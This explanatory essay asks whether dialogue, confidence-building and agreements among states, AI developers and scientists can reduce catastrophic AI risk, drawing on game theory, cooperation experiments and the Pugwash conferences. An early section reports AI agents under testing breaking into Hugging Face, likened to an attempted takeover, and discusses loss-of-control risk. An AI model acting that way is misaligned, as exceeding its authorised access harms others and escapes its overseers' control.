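# Can dialogue and cooperation among scientists, politicians and society reduce catastrophic risk from AI?

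## What do calls for dialogue on AI ask for, and what would count as success?

People who call for dialogue on AI want those who build, govern and study advanced AI to discuss, across companies and borders, how it might cause disaster. Scientists, company heads and ministers have made such calls for years, and heads of government now make them too. IBTimes UK's *AI Could Pose 'Catastrophic Risks' to Global Security, MI6 Chief Warns* (2026) reports that between 30 November and 5 December 2026, Britain's prime minister Andy Burnham called for international safeguards to keep AI under human control, King Charles III announced principles for developing it responsibly, and the head of MI6, the British foreign intelligence service, proposed cooperation with China on crisis hotlines, incident reporting and safety testing.

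The appeals concern catastrophic risk, the chance of harm on the scale of very many deaths or the collapse of vital systems. This includes existential risk, the chance of human extinction or permanent loss of control. People could cause catastrophic harm deliberately, by using AI to make weapons or attack computer networks. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence with advisers from over 30 countries and international bodies, report that several developers added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. AI could also cause harm that nobody intended. Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. Using evidence up to December 2025, they judged that existing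 systems lacked the capabilities for this. That judgement soon became dated. In 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Christiano and Wiblin (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, liken the course of the attack to an attempted AI takeover, but without the ambition to take over fully. AI could also lead to war, because a state that expects a rival's AI to leave it defenceless may prefer to strike first. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines what a leading power could do to convince other states that they need not.

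No country or company can remove these dangers by being careful on its own. If one country screens orders for synthetic DNA, a terrorist can order from a supplier in another, as *Theories of Change for Track II Diplomacy* points out. That study is by Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors and pays for some of these dialogues. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make the model work, it cannot recall the model. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, also compete with one another. Money that a developer spends on safety is money it cannot spend on capability, as Guest and Williams (2024) note in *Topics for track IIs*, so a careful company may fall behind a careless one whose accidents cross borders anyway. Caution can even backfire, as in Founders Pledge's example of a government that stockpiles medical countermeasures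 and so frightens a rival into starting a weapons programme.

### Who speaks to whom

Calls for dialogue come from different groups and address different audiences. Open letters address the public. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on dangerous technologies, published one that asked for a pause in giant AI experiments. Guest, Aird and Heide (2023), in *International AI safety dialogues*, cite it as an example of the concern that was spreading at the time. Scientists also write jointly to governments and research funders, as they did in August 2026 with *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which lists the safety research that most needs funding. Chatham House's *Where scientists can move the needle on global AI safety collaboration* (2024) argues that scientists have an advantage as messengers because they can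 admit uncertainty more easily than politicians can, but concedes that politicians can co-opt scientists.

Diplomats call official talks between governments Track I, unofficial talks among experts who speak for themselves Track II, and unofficial talks that officials also attend Track 1.5. The Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, and Tsinghua University in Beijing began a Track II dialogue on AI and national security in October 2019 and had held 11 rounds by January 2025, according to Brookings (2025). American and Chinese envoys met in Geneva in May 2024 for their governments' first official, or Track I, dialogue on AI. DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024) reported that experts from the two countries were holding a Track II dialogue in Thailand at about the same time. In practice the tracks overlap, and Founders Pledge finds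 the label "Track 1.5" unhelpful because participants on both sides usually brief their governments afterwards and Chinese participants attend only with official permission.

Summits bring together many governments, often with companies and campaigners. The United Nations opened its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026. *AI Poses 50% Risk to Humanity by 2030, Researcher Warns*, in The Asian Age, reports that 163 countries took part. Companies answer appeals with voluntary commitments, which are public promises that no law or court enforces, and states make them too. Bengio and colleagues note that in 2025, 12 companies published or updated documents that set out how they would manage the risks of more capable models.

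The appeals differ even more in what they ask for than in who makes them. At the modest end, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) proposes that Washington and Beijing exchange technical practices on matters such as cybersecurity without negotiating anything. Others ask for confidence-building measures, which are small steps, such as a notification channel, that reduce mistrust before larger agreements. *The Closing Window* (2026) suggests that the two governments tell each other where their large AI data centres are and what their internal systems can do. Some appeals go further and ask for red lines, which are AI capabilities or uses that the parties agree nobody may ever develop or allow. The physicist Anthony Aguirre pressed for these alongside the UN General Assembly in September 2025. According to *AI Safety Connect Addresses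 a Key Concern at the U.N. General Assembly* in Communications of the ACM, he wanted scientists to share what they know and politicians to agree on the boundaries. The most ambitious proposals, such as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), begin with transparency, move on to joint research and end with a formal treaty with checks.

### From an appeal to a smaller risk

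Whatever an appeal asks for, several things have to happen before it reduces the chance of catastrophe, or at least before anyone can count on it having done so. People who can act on the appeal have to hear it, come to share a view of the danger, commit to something, and change their behaviour. Others then have to be able to check that the behaviour has changed.

Each of these steps can fail even if the ones before it succeed. A minister may hear a warning and think it exaggerated. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons, reports the view that a multilateral agreement will remain unlikely until the major powers share an understanding of what stability would mean and what they would gain from collective restraint. A company may accept the warning, promise to act on it, and carry on as before. Its promise was then cheap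 talk, a statement that requires no sacrifice and binds nobody. A country may hold back, but if its rival can't tell, the rival has little reason to do the same. This is why so many proposals emphasize verification, the means by which one party can check that another is keeping an agreement.

Some invented numbers show what this does to the odds. Suppose that each step is about as likely as not, given that the earlier ones have come off:

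| Step | Chance, given the steps before it | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| Decision-makers hear the appeal | 50% | 50% |
| They share a view of the danger | 40% | 20% |
| They commit to something | 50% | 10% |
| Behaviour changes | 40% | 4% |
| Others can check it | 50% | 2% |

None of these guesses is pessimistic, yet their product is only one in fifty. If verified restraint would cut the chance of a catastrophe from 10% to 8%, the appeal would reduce it by an expected 2% of those two percentage points, which is 0.04 of a point, or one chance in 2,500.

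Whether a chance this small is worth pursuing depends on the stakes and the cost. One chance in 2,500 of preventing a catastrophe that would kill 100 million people amounts to 40,000 lives saved in expectation. Founders Pledge puts the usual cost of a session of Track II dialogue at $100,000 to $300,000. A hundred sessions at the top of that range would cost $30 million, or $750 for each expected life saved. If each of the five odds in the table were half as large, their product would be 32 times smaller and the cost per expected life would rise to $24,000, which is still far less than rich countries pay to save a life through road or air safety.

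This calculation is too speculative to rely on. Every input except the price of a session is made up, and people can justify almost any small gamble by assuming it might prevent a large enough disaster. The chain also omits some ways dialogue could help, since a crisis hotline could stop a war even if nobody had committed to anything about AI development. More importantly, the calculation leaves out possible harm. If the same hundred sessions also had a 2% chance of raising the risk by two points, for example by spreading know-how that speeds up the race, there would be no net benefit. Because the estimated gains are so small, the first question to settle is whether the net effect is positive.

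### Why nobody can simply measure the result

Strictly speaking, an appeal or dialogue succeeds if it makes catastrophe less likely than it would otherwise have been. The difference it makes is called its counterfactual effect. Nobody can observe either the actual chance of catastrophe or what the chance would have been without the appeal or dialogue.

The first difficulty is estimating the catastrophe rate. No AI catastrophe on this scale has happened, so there is no record from which to compute a frequency, and informed people disagree enormously. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a Forecasting Research Institute study in which, at the start, the median forecast of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 0.1% among sceptics and 25% among worried participants. In September 2026, Paul Christiano, a researcher who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation,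 put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three. He calls these figures subjective, and Inc. Russia fairly adds that there is no generally accepted mathematical model for calculating such a probability.

Waiting to see what happens would not tell us much about whether dialogue works either. If dialogue halved Christiano's 15% risk, which is a generous assumption, the probability of three years without a catastrophe would be 92.5% with dialogue and 85% without it. Three years without a catastrophe would therefore favour the hypothesis that dialogue halved the risk by only 1.09 to 1, and a catastrophe would favour the hypothesis that dialogue had no effect by only two to one.

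So the evidence has to come from the steps in between. Researchers can check whether the officials who matter read a warning, whether forecasts or stated positions changed after a meeting, what the parties signed, whether a developer then delayed a release or changed a test, and whether an outsider could confirm it. Signatures and attendance lists are the easiest to count, but they are mainly evidence about the first steps. The attendance of 163 countries in Geneva, for example, is almost no evidence of what any laboratory did the following month. A changed decision that an outsider can confirm is much better evidence, but it is also much rarer.

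It is even harder to establish what would have happened without the dialogue. Governments tend to agree to talk when they already want relations to improve, so talks and good outcomes will occur together even where the talks had no effect. Founders Pledge cites a study by the political scientist Tobias Böhmelt, who found that official mediation of conflicts was about 1.2 times as effective when unofficial tracks ran alongside it. Founders Pledge calls this weak evidence for that reason, and warns that people who run dialogues like to take credit for treaties. Guest and colleagues sensibly advise organisers to keep secret who said what, so that participants speak freely, but this also hides when somebody changed their mind. With AI, alarming incidents and alarmed appeals also come at the same time, so a company that tightens its controls after a break-in by its own agents may be responding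 to scientists or only to the incident. The most convincing cases will be those in which documents or several independent witnesses trace a particular idea from a meeting to a decision that nobody was about to take anyway.

### Trust first, or enforcement first

Supporters of gradual engagement hold that talk builds the trust that binding agreements need. Guest and colleagues call dialogue a possible "stepping stone" to deeper cooperation, because treaties and regulators need international agreement, and people who have never met or settled on terms will not produce it. *The Closing Window* argues that international restraint requires at least enough trust between the major powers for them to accept mutual verification, and sees sharing information as a way to build that trust. This view fits best if the rivals are in an assurance game, in which each side prefers restraint if it expects restraint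 from the other and prefers to race otherwise, so changing expectations can change behaviour.

The opposing position is that appeals without enforcement leave the race unchanged. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats rivalry over AI safety between states as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would prefer joint restraint. Friendlier expectations do not help in that case. The payoffs have to change, and the paper proposes that democracies admit only verifiably safe AI to their markets. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, derives that a pause between rival powers can hold only if the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains from cooperating. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, welcomed world leaders' calls for pacing and coordination at the UN in September 2026, but wanted practical solutions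 to follow. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) suggests that rapid progress towards global governance may become politically possible only in a crisis.

Part of this disagreement is about whether trust or inspection must come first. *The Closing Window* supports inspection as strongly as advocates of enforcement do, but predicts that rivals will refuse inspectors until they have some trust in each other. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* proposes avoiding this problem with cryptographic records of how an AI system was built and run, so that states could demand proof instead of relying on diplomatic assurances. Rivals would still have to agree on which records to exchange and what to do about a false one, which seems hard to do without talking.

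## When can talk change what rivals do?

A promise changes a rival's behaviour only if believing it would lead the rival to act differently. Suppose two frontier developers each choose either to race or to show restraint, which means testing carefully and accepting the delays. If both show restraint, each gets a payoff of 4. If both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 5 and the other gets 0.

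| What the developer does | What its rival does | Payoff if racing is harmless | Payoff if any racing costs both of them 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrains | Restrains | 4 | 4 |
| Races | Restrains | 5 | 3 |
| Races | Races | 2 | 0 |
| Restrains | Races | 0 | −2 |

If racing is harmless, the developers are in a prisoner's dilemma. Racing gives a developer a payoff of 5 instead of 4 if its rival holds back, and 2 instead of 0 if its rival races. So even a developer that fully trusts its rival's promise to hold back will race, and both end up with 2 when they could have had 4.

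Now suppose both developers come to believe that if either or both race, there is a 2% chance of a disaster that each would count as a loss of 100, which is an expected loss of 2 for each. Racing against a rival that holds back now yields 3, less than the 4 each gets if both hold back, so the developers are in an assurance game. If a developer thinks its rival will hold back with probability q, its expected payoff is 4q − 2(1 − q), or 6q − 2, from holding back and 3q from racing. Holding back is better when q is above 2/3. A developer that thinks its rival is equally likely to race or hold back will therefore race, even though it accepts that racing may end in disaster and would prefer to hold back if it could count on its rival to do the same.

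Talk can therefore influence the developers both by persuading them of the danger, which changes the payoffs, and by reassuring them about each other's intentions, which raises q.

Greater harm from racing can partly make up for less confidence in a rival's restraint, and vice versa. If racing by even one developer takes L points from everyone instead of 2, the same algebra gives a required probability of 2/(1 + L) that the rival will hold back. When L is 1 or less, a developer has no reason to hold back even if it is certain its rival will. When L is 3, it needs to think its rival's restraint slightly more likely than not, and when L is 9, it needs to put the chance above 20%. The required probability never reaches zero, because in this example one racer creates the whole danger, so a developer that holds back alone gives up 2 points without making anyone safer.

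That assumption matters a lot. If each racer instead adds its own loss of m to everyone, and m is above 2, each does better by holding back whatever its rival does, and nobody needs a promise. So a company considering holding back alone should want to know how much danger it would add to a race already under way.

Both sides also have to be persuaded, and each has to know that the other has been. If one developer thinks that racing lowers everyone's payoff by 2 and its rival thinks that it lowers it by only 0.5, the rival will race regardless, and the first developer, knowing this, will race too. AI experts disagree about the danger by much more than a factor of four. A warning also fails to slow a developer that trusts its own engineers and thinks that only its rival's racing is dangerous. If the rival holds back, this developer expects 5 from racing and 4 from restraint. If the rival races,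 it expects 0 from racing and −2 from restraint. It is back in a prisoner's dilemma, because racing gives it a higher payoff whatever the rival does.

### Would a racer promise restraint anyway?

Reassurance faces an objection that the game theorist Robert Aumann raised in 1990. In the last column of the table, a developer that plans to race gets 3 if its rival holds back and 0 if its rival races. It therefore wants the rival to hold back, and promising restraint is the obvious way to bring that about. A developer that plans to hold back will make the same promise, so the promise is no evidence of what a developer plans to do.

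Aumann's argument persuaded John Harsanyi, who had helped build the theory of how players choose among several stable outcomes. Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, quotes him as giving up the idea that players will favour an outcome because it is better for everyone. Harsanyi came to expect them to settle on whichever outcome is less risky for a player who is unsure of the other. The economists Joseph Farrell and Matthew Rabin thought Aumann's argument was strong but suspected that talk would work anyway. In an assurance game, a speaker who expects the rival to believe a promise of restraint does best by keeping it, since joint restraint yields 4 and cheating yields 3. Lying makes sense only for a speaker who doubts that the rival will believe the promise. Both views are internally consistent, so experiments are needed to determine which one describes how people behave.

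Charness ran the experiment with 252 people in Barcelona, nearly all of them students. In each of ten rounds, he paired them anonymously with changing partners. One member of each pair marked their intended choice on paper, and then both chose. In the mildest version of the game, two players who cooperated got 90 pesetas each, and two who played safe got 70 each. A player who cooperated alone got 50, while the partner got 80. In that version, a player earns more on average by cooperating only if the partner cooperates with a probability above 2/3, the same threshold as in the example of the two developers.

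In this version, both players cooperated in 84% of pairings with messages and 21% without. Charness also tried riskier versions, including one in which cooperating makes sense only if a player is more than 7/8 sure that the partner will cooperate too, and the results hardly changed. Across all versions, both players cooperated in 86% of pairings with a message and 16% without one. As Aumann predicted, nearly everybody promised to cooperate (95% of senders did), but he was wrong that receivers would learn nothing from the promise.

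Charness then let people send the same messages in a prisoner's dilemma. Senders still promised to cooperate 79% of the time, but only 7 of the 71 who promised cooperated, and both players cooperated in just 2 of 90 pairings. A player who cheated a cooperative partner gained 30 pesetas, about 20 American cents. These students were willing to break a written promise for 20 cents, but rarely broke one when they had nothing to gain. This is close to what the payoffs predict, and it is a reason to consider the payoffs before the promises.

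Timing also mattered. When senders had chosen their moves before writing their messages, and receivers knew this, both players cooperated only 38% of the time. Two of the six groups almost always cooperated, and two soon stopped almost entirely. Farrell had guessed that the order would matter, although in strict theory it shouldn't. If the same holds for companies, a developer's pledge of restraint will influence rivals more if it comes before the developer has bought its chips and scheduled its training run.

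Clark, Kay and Sefton, whose work Charness discusses, got weaker results when they let both players send messages by computer in a game of Aumann's type. Players promised to cooperate 81% of the time but cooperated only 42% of the time, compared with 19% when they could not communicate. Charness repeated the game with their payoffs and his own one-way paper messages, and both players cooperated in 84% of pairings, so the payoffs do not explain the difference. Perhaps two promises are harder to interpret than one. But Cooper and colleagues had earlier found that both players cooperated more often with two-way messages (90%) than with one-way messages (53%), in a game where a player who meant to play safe had nothing to gain from misleading the other. The experiments suggest that talk helps in assurance games generally, and that it helps most where players gain nothing by misleading each other,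 which is not true of rival AI developers.

### Racing while everyone accepts the danger

Real developers can choose degrees of restraint between perfect and none. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and picks a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

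All the teams in this model know that skimping on safety is dangerous, but they do it anyway. Suppose first that no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. All n teams then choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning rather than losing to a rival is worth s × e to it. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases in which the team would have won anyway. Teams keep cutting until the gain per unit of safety cut, se/μ, equals the loss, 1/n, which happens at s = μ/(en). If μ/(en) is more than 1, they take full precautions.

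More teams make this worse because of the 1/n. A team in a crowded race will probably lose, so it bears little of the risk from its own carelessness, while a small lead is worth as much to it as before. Putting μ = 1 into the model's formulas gives these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
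| 2 teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Knowing more about rivals' capabilities can raise the danger. When all capabilities are public, the leading team can see how far behind the runner-up is, and it needs to cut safety only enough that the runner-up will not think it worth catching up. The resulting safety level equals the team's lead divided by the level of enmity, e, so a team with a narrower lead takes more risk. With two teams and μ = 1, the average lead is 1/3, so at full enmity the winner's safety averages 1/3 and the risk is 67%. Teams that don't know their rivals' capabilities cannot react to a close race because they can't tell that it is close.

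Armstrong and his co-authors conclude that the danger is lowest when nobody knows anything. They defend this case as realistic, noting that researchers in 2013 did not know how hard AI was to build or which route would lead there. The assumption fits companies that constantly test their own models less well. If each developer already knows roughly where it stands, the useful comparison is between the last two columns. With two teams at an enmity of 0.5, sharing information lowers the risk from 56% to 42%. But with μ = 2, where capability counts for more and corner-cutting for less, sharing raises the risk from 19% to 23%. In this model, proposals such as the one in *The Closing Window*, that governments tell each other what their internal systems can do, could therefore raise or lower the risk.

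Reducing enmity is the safer aim, since it lowers the risk in every column of the table. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust between nations, sharing discoveries, merging projects and agreeing on common aims. Besides persuading and reassuring, talk can therefore change the payoffs by making a rival's victory less frightening, without making anyone more afraid of AI.

The percentages are not forecasts. In the model, teams choose once and never negotiate, and a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as human extinction. That seems a poor description of most companies, and a lower enmity gives less alarming percentages.

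Penalties, such as the market ban on unsafe AI that *Some Simple Economics of AGI* proposes, also change the payoffs. In the example of the two developers, with racing otherwise harmless, a penalty of more than 2 for racing would make restraint the better choice whatever the rival did. A penalty of 1.5 would turn the dilemma into an assurance game, in which restraint is the better choice if the rival is more likely than not to show restraint too. Promises could then affect what the developers do, so enforcement too weak to prevent racing by itself can still make talk useful.

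In Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock*, a pause depends on affordable monitoring because rivals need to know whether the other side is keeping its word. *Racing to the Precipice* warns about a different kind of information, how close the race is, so the two papers conflict less than they seem to. A dialogue could in principle try to share the first kind and withhold the second, though an inspector who counts a rival's chips will learn something about both.

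### Promises that theory expects people to break

Talking usually makes people much more likely to cooperate in laboratory prisoner's dilemmas, though it would make no difference if they cared only about their own winnings. Sally (1995), in *Conversation and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, reviewed 35 years of published experiments and found that the chance to meet and talk raised the rate of cooperation by about 40 percentage points on average. Pure self-interest was usually a bad predictor of what people did, and it was worst at predicting the effect of language.

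A later meta-analysis, Balliet (2010), *Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, pooled 45 estimates and found that communication raised cooperation by 1.01 standard deviations. If cooperation follows a bell curve, the average person who could talk cooperated more than about 84% of those who could not. The effect was 1.21 for face-to-face discussion but only 0.46 for written messages. This may partly explain why the marks on paper did so little in Charness's prisoner's dilemma, though he also kept his players anonymous and changed their partners. What people can say also seems to matter. In some repeated games, free conversation in a chat room worked almost as well as meeting in person, while exchanging only numbers had no effect.

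For AI, this suggests that meetings are better than open letters for reassuring rivals, but only if the decision-makers themselves attend.

The best-known experiments on promises and punishment come from the political scientist Elinor Ostrom and her colleagues. *Covenants with and without a Sword* (Ostrom, Walker and Gardner, 1992) compared agreements without punishment, punishment without agreements, and both together. Players repeatedly divided tokens between a safe investment that paid 5 cents and a shared resource that, like a fishing ground, paid well until the group put too much into it. Each player gained by putting in more, but all of them lost if everybody did.

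Ostrom (1998), in *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons*, gives the results. When players had 10 tokens per round and could not talk, they earned 37% of the possible maximum. The experimenters then let them sit together before each round, after which they returned to their terminals and decided in private. Earnings rose to nearly 100%, and players broke the group's agreement in only 19 of 368 decisions, or 5%. With 25 tokens each, a player could do more damage and had more to gain from cheating:

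| Rules for players with 25 tokens | Share of maximum earnings | Agreements broken |
|---|---|---|
| No talk and no fines | −3% | no agreement |
| Talk before every round | 62% | 13% |
| Fines without talk | 39%, but the costs of fining cancelled the gain | no agreement |
| One talk, then fines | 85%, or 69% after the costs of fining | not given |
| Groups that agreed on their own fines | 93% | 4% |
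| Groups that had this option but reached no agreement | 56% | 42% |

Groups that could talk but not fine each other did much better than groups that could fine but not talk. Some players who were fined took revenge on those they suspected of fining them, who were often the most cooperative members of the group. After a discussion, people knew what a fine was for. They were also surprisingly good at shaming each other. Ostrom reports that a remark such as "some scumbucket is investing more than we agreed upon" was often enough to make a cheat keep to the agreement, even though nobody knew who the cheat was.

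These figures are some of the best evidence for those who think that talk has to come before enforcement. *Communication trumps penalties in new study of social-ecological systems* (2010) reports a similar result from a later experiment, in which participants steered avatars around a screen to harvest shared tokens. But the last two rows of the table compare only four groups with two, and the groups chose for themselves whether to adopt fines. People who can agree on a system of fines probably get along better anyway, so the gap between 93% and 56% overstates the effect of the fines. Players in all these groups also learned the total investment after each round without having to pay for the information or trust anyone to supply it. They therefore always knew when somebody had cheated, whereas rival states would have to build the means of finding out.

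Talk does not always reassure. In another experiment, researchers asked players before and after a conversation how likely they thought their partner was to cooperate, and how sure they were. Talking made them surer by about 12 percentage points. Greater certainty went with more cooperation among players who expected their partner to cooperate, and with less among those who didn't. Two governments whose talks confirm their suspicions of each other may both speed up their AI development.

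### Disasters with a known and an unknown threshold

Overfishing gets gradually worse, whereas an AI catastrophe might come all at once, after a developer crosses a dangerous threshold. Climate researchers have studied games with this kind of sudden loss. In the best-known, *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008), six players each start with €40. In each of ten rounds, they anonymously put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reaches €120, they keep whatever they have left. If it falls short, they lose all of that with a probability they know in advance.

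If each player gives a fair share of €20 and the group succeeds, each keeps €20 for certain. A player who gives nothing in a group that fails keeps an average of €4 if the probability of loss is 90%, and €20 if it is 50%. Players therefore have much more reason to contribute when the risk is high, and half of the groups facing a high risk reached the target. Groups generally failed when the expected loss was no bigger than the average contribution the target required.

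The groups that failed at high risk are more relevant here. Nobody had to persuade these players of the danger, since the experimenter had told them the odds and would apply them, but they still failed by small margins. They were in an assurance game, where each player does best by cooperating if the others do, and they weren't confident that the others would. A developer that thinks its rival is as likely to race as not is in the same position.

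In a follow-up experiment, 240 students played in groups of six for the same €120. Some groups began with unequal wealth, as if rich members had already profited from past pollution, and some could make non-binding announcements of how much they intended to give. Inequality made success less likely, and announcements made it more likely. All the successful groups settled on a shared idea of fairness and evened out the inequality they had started with. The leaders in the AI race have much more to lose from a pause than those behind them, so this result suggests that talks will have to address who gives up what, and that a common fear of disaster will not settle that question by itself.

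In these games, everyone knew the threshold for disaster. Barrett explains that the UN's climate convention also implies a threshold, a concentration of greenhouse gases below which the climate is safe and above which it is dangerous, but nobody knows what that concentration is. Experiments in 2012 tested how this uncertainty affects groups whose members can communicate before they contribute. Groups that knew the threshold almost always avoided disaster, even when they were unsure how bad the disaster would be. Cooperation collapsed when they were unsure where the threshold lay.

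To see why, suppose that players in the €120 game can give any sum, that each has about €20 left, and that missing the target brings a 90% chance of losing those savings. If the target is equally likely to lie anywhere between €115 and €125, each euro that a player withholds within that range raises the chance of missing it by 10 percentage points. Withholding a euro therefore costs her an expected €1.80 (10% × 90% × €20) and saves her only €1, so she contributes it. If the target could lie anywhere between €60 and €180, a withheld euro raises the chance of missing it by only 1 in 120, for an expected loss of 15 cents. She keeps the euro, as does everyone else, and disaster becomes more likely even though the players fear it as much as before. For the two developers, an uncertain threshold likewise turns an assurance game back into a prisoner's dilemma.

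Further experiments in 2014 varied the uncertainty about where the threshold lay. Groups often avoided crossing the threshold when the uncertainty was below a certain level, but almost never did when it was higher. Modest progress in locating the danger may therefore have no effect until it brings uncertainty below that level, when it may have a large one.

This makes appeals about AI less promising, because the capability at which a system would escape human control is much less certain than the target in any of these games. Groups here failed despite a shared sense of danger, which people who call for dialogue often hope will be enough. The results do favour joint research on where dangerous capabilities begin. They also suggest a weakness in red lines. Negotiators can set a line at a definite point, but if crossing it slightly adds only slightly to the risk, each developer will be tempted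 to do so. A red line works like a known threshold only if whoever crosses it faces a definite consequence.

### From students to states and companies

Laboratory games omit a lot, and some of the omissions make their results too pessimistic. Charness's players met as strangers and never learned who had deceived them. A handful of frontier developers and two leading states deal with each other for years, so a reputation for lying would harm them. Charness notes that this could make coordination easier outside the laboratory.

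The difference in stakes is less encouraging. His participants earned about $10 each. In Ostrom's experiments, the rate of broken agreements rose from 5% to 13% when players had more tokens to cheat with, and it would probably rise further if the prize were a dominant position in AI. No experiment has tested, or could test, promises with stakes that high.

Companies and states also don't feel shame as a person does. Ostrom's players made their own promises and heard the insults directly. A scientist or diplomat who gives an assurance about AI may have no say in whether a company keeps it, and the next chief executive or president may never have heard of it. Balliet and Van Lange pooled 212 estimates of the link between trust and cooperation and found it weaker between groups than between individuals. In *Extortionate strategies dominate the climate change game*, Milinski (2015) divided 18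 players into six "countries" of three, a setup slightly closer to world politics. The strategies that did best were extortionate ones, in which a player holds back and profits from others' efforts to make up the difference.

Perhaps the most important difference is how much cheating a group can tolerate. A fishing ground survives if 5% of its users cheat, but if a single reckless developer can cause a catastrophe, safety depends on nobody cheating at all. Suppose five developers each keep their word 95% of the time, as the best-behaved participants who could talk did in Ostrom's experiments, and their lapses are independent. The chance that all five keep their word is 77% on one occasion and 8% over ten. Even success rates that are impressive in the laboratory would then be far too low. With two developers, the chances would be 90% and 36%, so a dialogue that led rivals to merge their most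 dangerous projects could do more good than one that made each slightly more honest.

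## What did Cold War dialogue between scientists achieve?

From 1957, Soviet and Western scientists met regularly during the Cold War to discuss how to avoid nuclear war. The strongest claim anyone makes for these meetings is that they helped persuade Soviet leaders to give up the chance of defending their country against nuclear missiles.

### How the Pugwash Conferences began

In March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, in the Pacific. The explosion was much larger than expected, and its fallout sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat and killed one of them. In July 1955 Albert Einstein, the philosopher Bertrand Russell and nine others warned in a manifesto that the future of the human race was in doubt, and asked scientists to meet and discuss the danger. Two years later, 22 scientists from ten countries met in Pugwash, a fishing village in Nova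 Scotia, on the estate of the steel magnate Cyrus Eaton, who paid for the meeting. It became the first of the Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs, which still take place.

*The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War* (Kraft, Nehring and Sachse, 2018) describes conferences that scientists attended by invitation, speaking for themselves and not for their governments. They argued in private and then published a statement of their main conclusions. By 1962 attendance had grown to 175, and national groups and smaller study groups kept people in contact between conferences. The conferences mattered because in 1957 Soviet and American scientists had almost no other way to discuss nuclear policy with each other.

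The participants were less independent than this suggests. The Soviet government controlled who could attend and watched what they said, hoping to use the conferences for propaganda. Soviet scientists had to avoid contradicting their government too openly, while convincing Western colleagues that they were really interested in compromise. Worried about appearances, Pugwash stopped taking Eaton's money after many Americans came to see him as pro-Soviet. But spying on the conferences also exposed the Soviet government to the scientists' ideas, which may have helped those ideas spread.

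### Why a shield can be dangerous

By the early 1960s both superpowers were working on anti-ballistic missiles, which shoot down incoming nuclear missiles. Some American scientists came to think that these defences would speed up the arms race and make war more likely in a crisis, even though protecting your own cities doesn't seem aggressive.

Suppose, for illustration, that each side has 1,000 warheads, and a surprise attack would destroy 800 of the victim's before it could launch them. The remaining 200 are enough to devastate the attacker, so neither side attacks. Now suppose each side also has a defence around its cities that can stop 300 warheads. A country that strikes first faces only 200 warheads in return and can stop them all, while a country that waits loses most of its warheads and cannot hit back. In a crisis, each side therefore has a reason to attack first and knows that the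 other does too.

Either side can restore its ability to retaliate by building more warheads. If a surprise attack would still destroy four-fifths of them, that side would need 2,500 to have 500 left, of which 200 would get past the other side's defence. Both sides would then have paid for a defence and two and a half times as many warheads, and would be as vulnerable as before.

The physicist Frank von Hippel (2025) recounts in *The Role of Scientists in Reducing Nuclear Threats* that the Soviet Union began to put interceptors around Moscow in 1962 and eventually built 64. The United States responded by developing missiles that carried several warheads each, which added thousands of warheads to its arsenal.

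In terms of the earlier example of two developers, the American scientists had to change what the Soviet side thought it would gain from racing.

### How the argument reached Moscow

The Americans had worked out their case before they brought it to Pugwash, and their Soviet colleagues were not persuaded at first. The theory that each country is safer when its rival can hit back was unfamiliar to them, because the Soviet military still planned to strike first if it saw an attack coming. In January 1964 the head of the Soviet Pugwash delegation was deeply sceptical. Later that year, after more informal meetings with American scientists, he was more sympathetic, according to two Americans who had met him before and after those meetings. His change of mind is the best documented. Others probably changed their minds too, but few records survive of what Soviet scientists thought.

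Much of this persuasion happened outside the main conferences. Paul Doty of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences and Mikhail Millionshchikov of the Soviet Academy of Sciences chaired a small study group that grew out of Pugwash and included some of their governments' advisers. Gronlund (2023), in *Physicists Built the Bomb, Urged Restraint Too*, credits this group with helping to change Soviet scientists' views. She also credits a 1968 *Scientific American* article by the physicists Hans Bethe and Richard Garwin, which anyone could read without attending a meeting.

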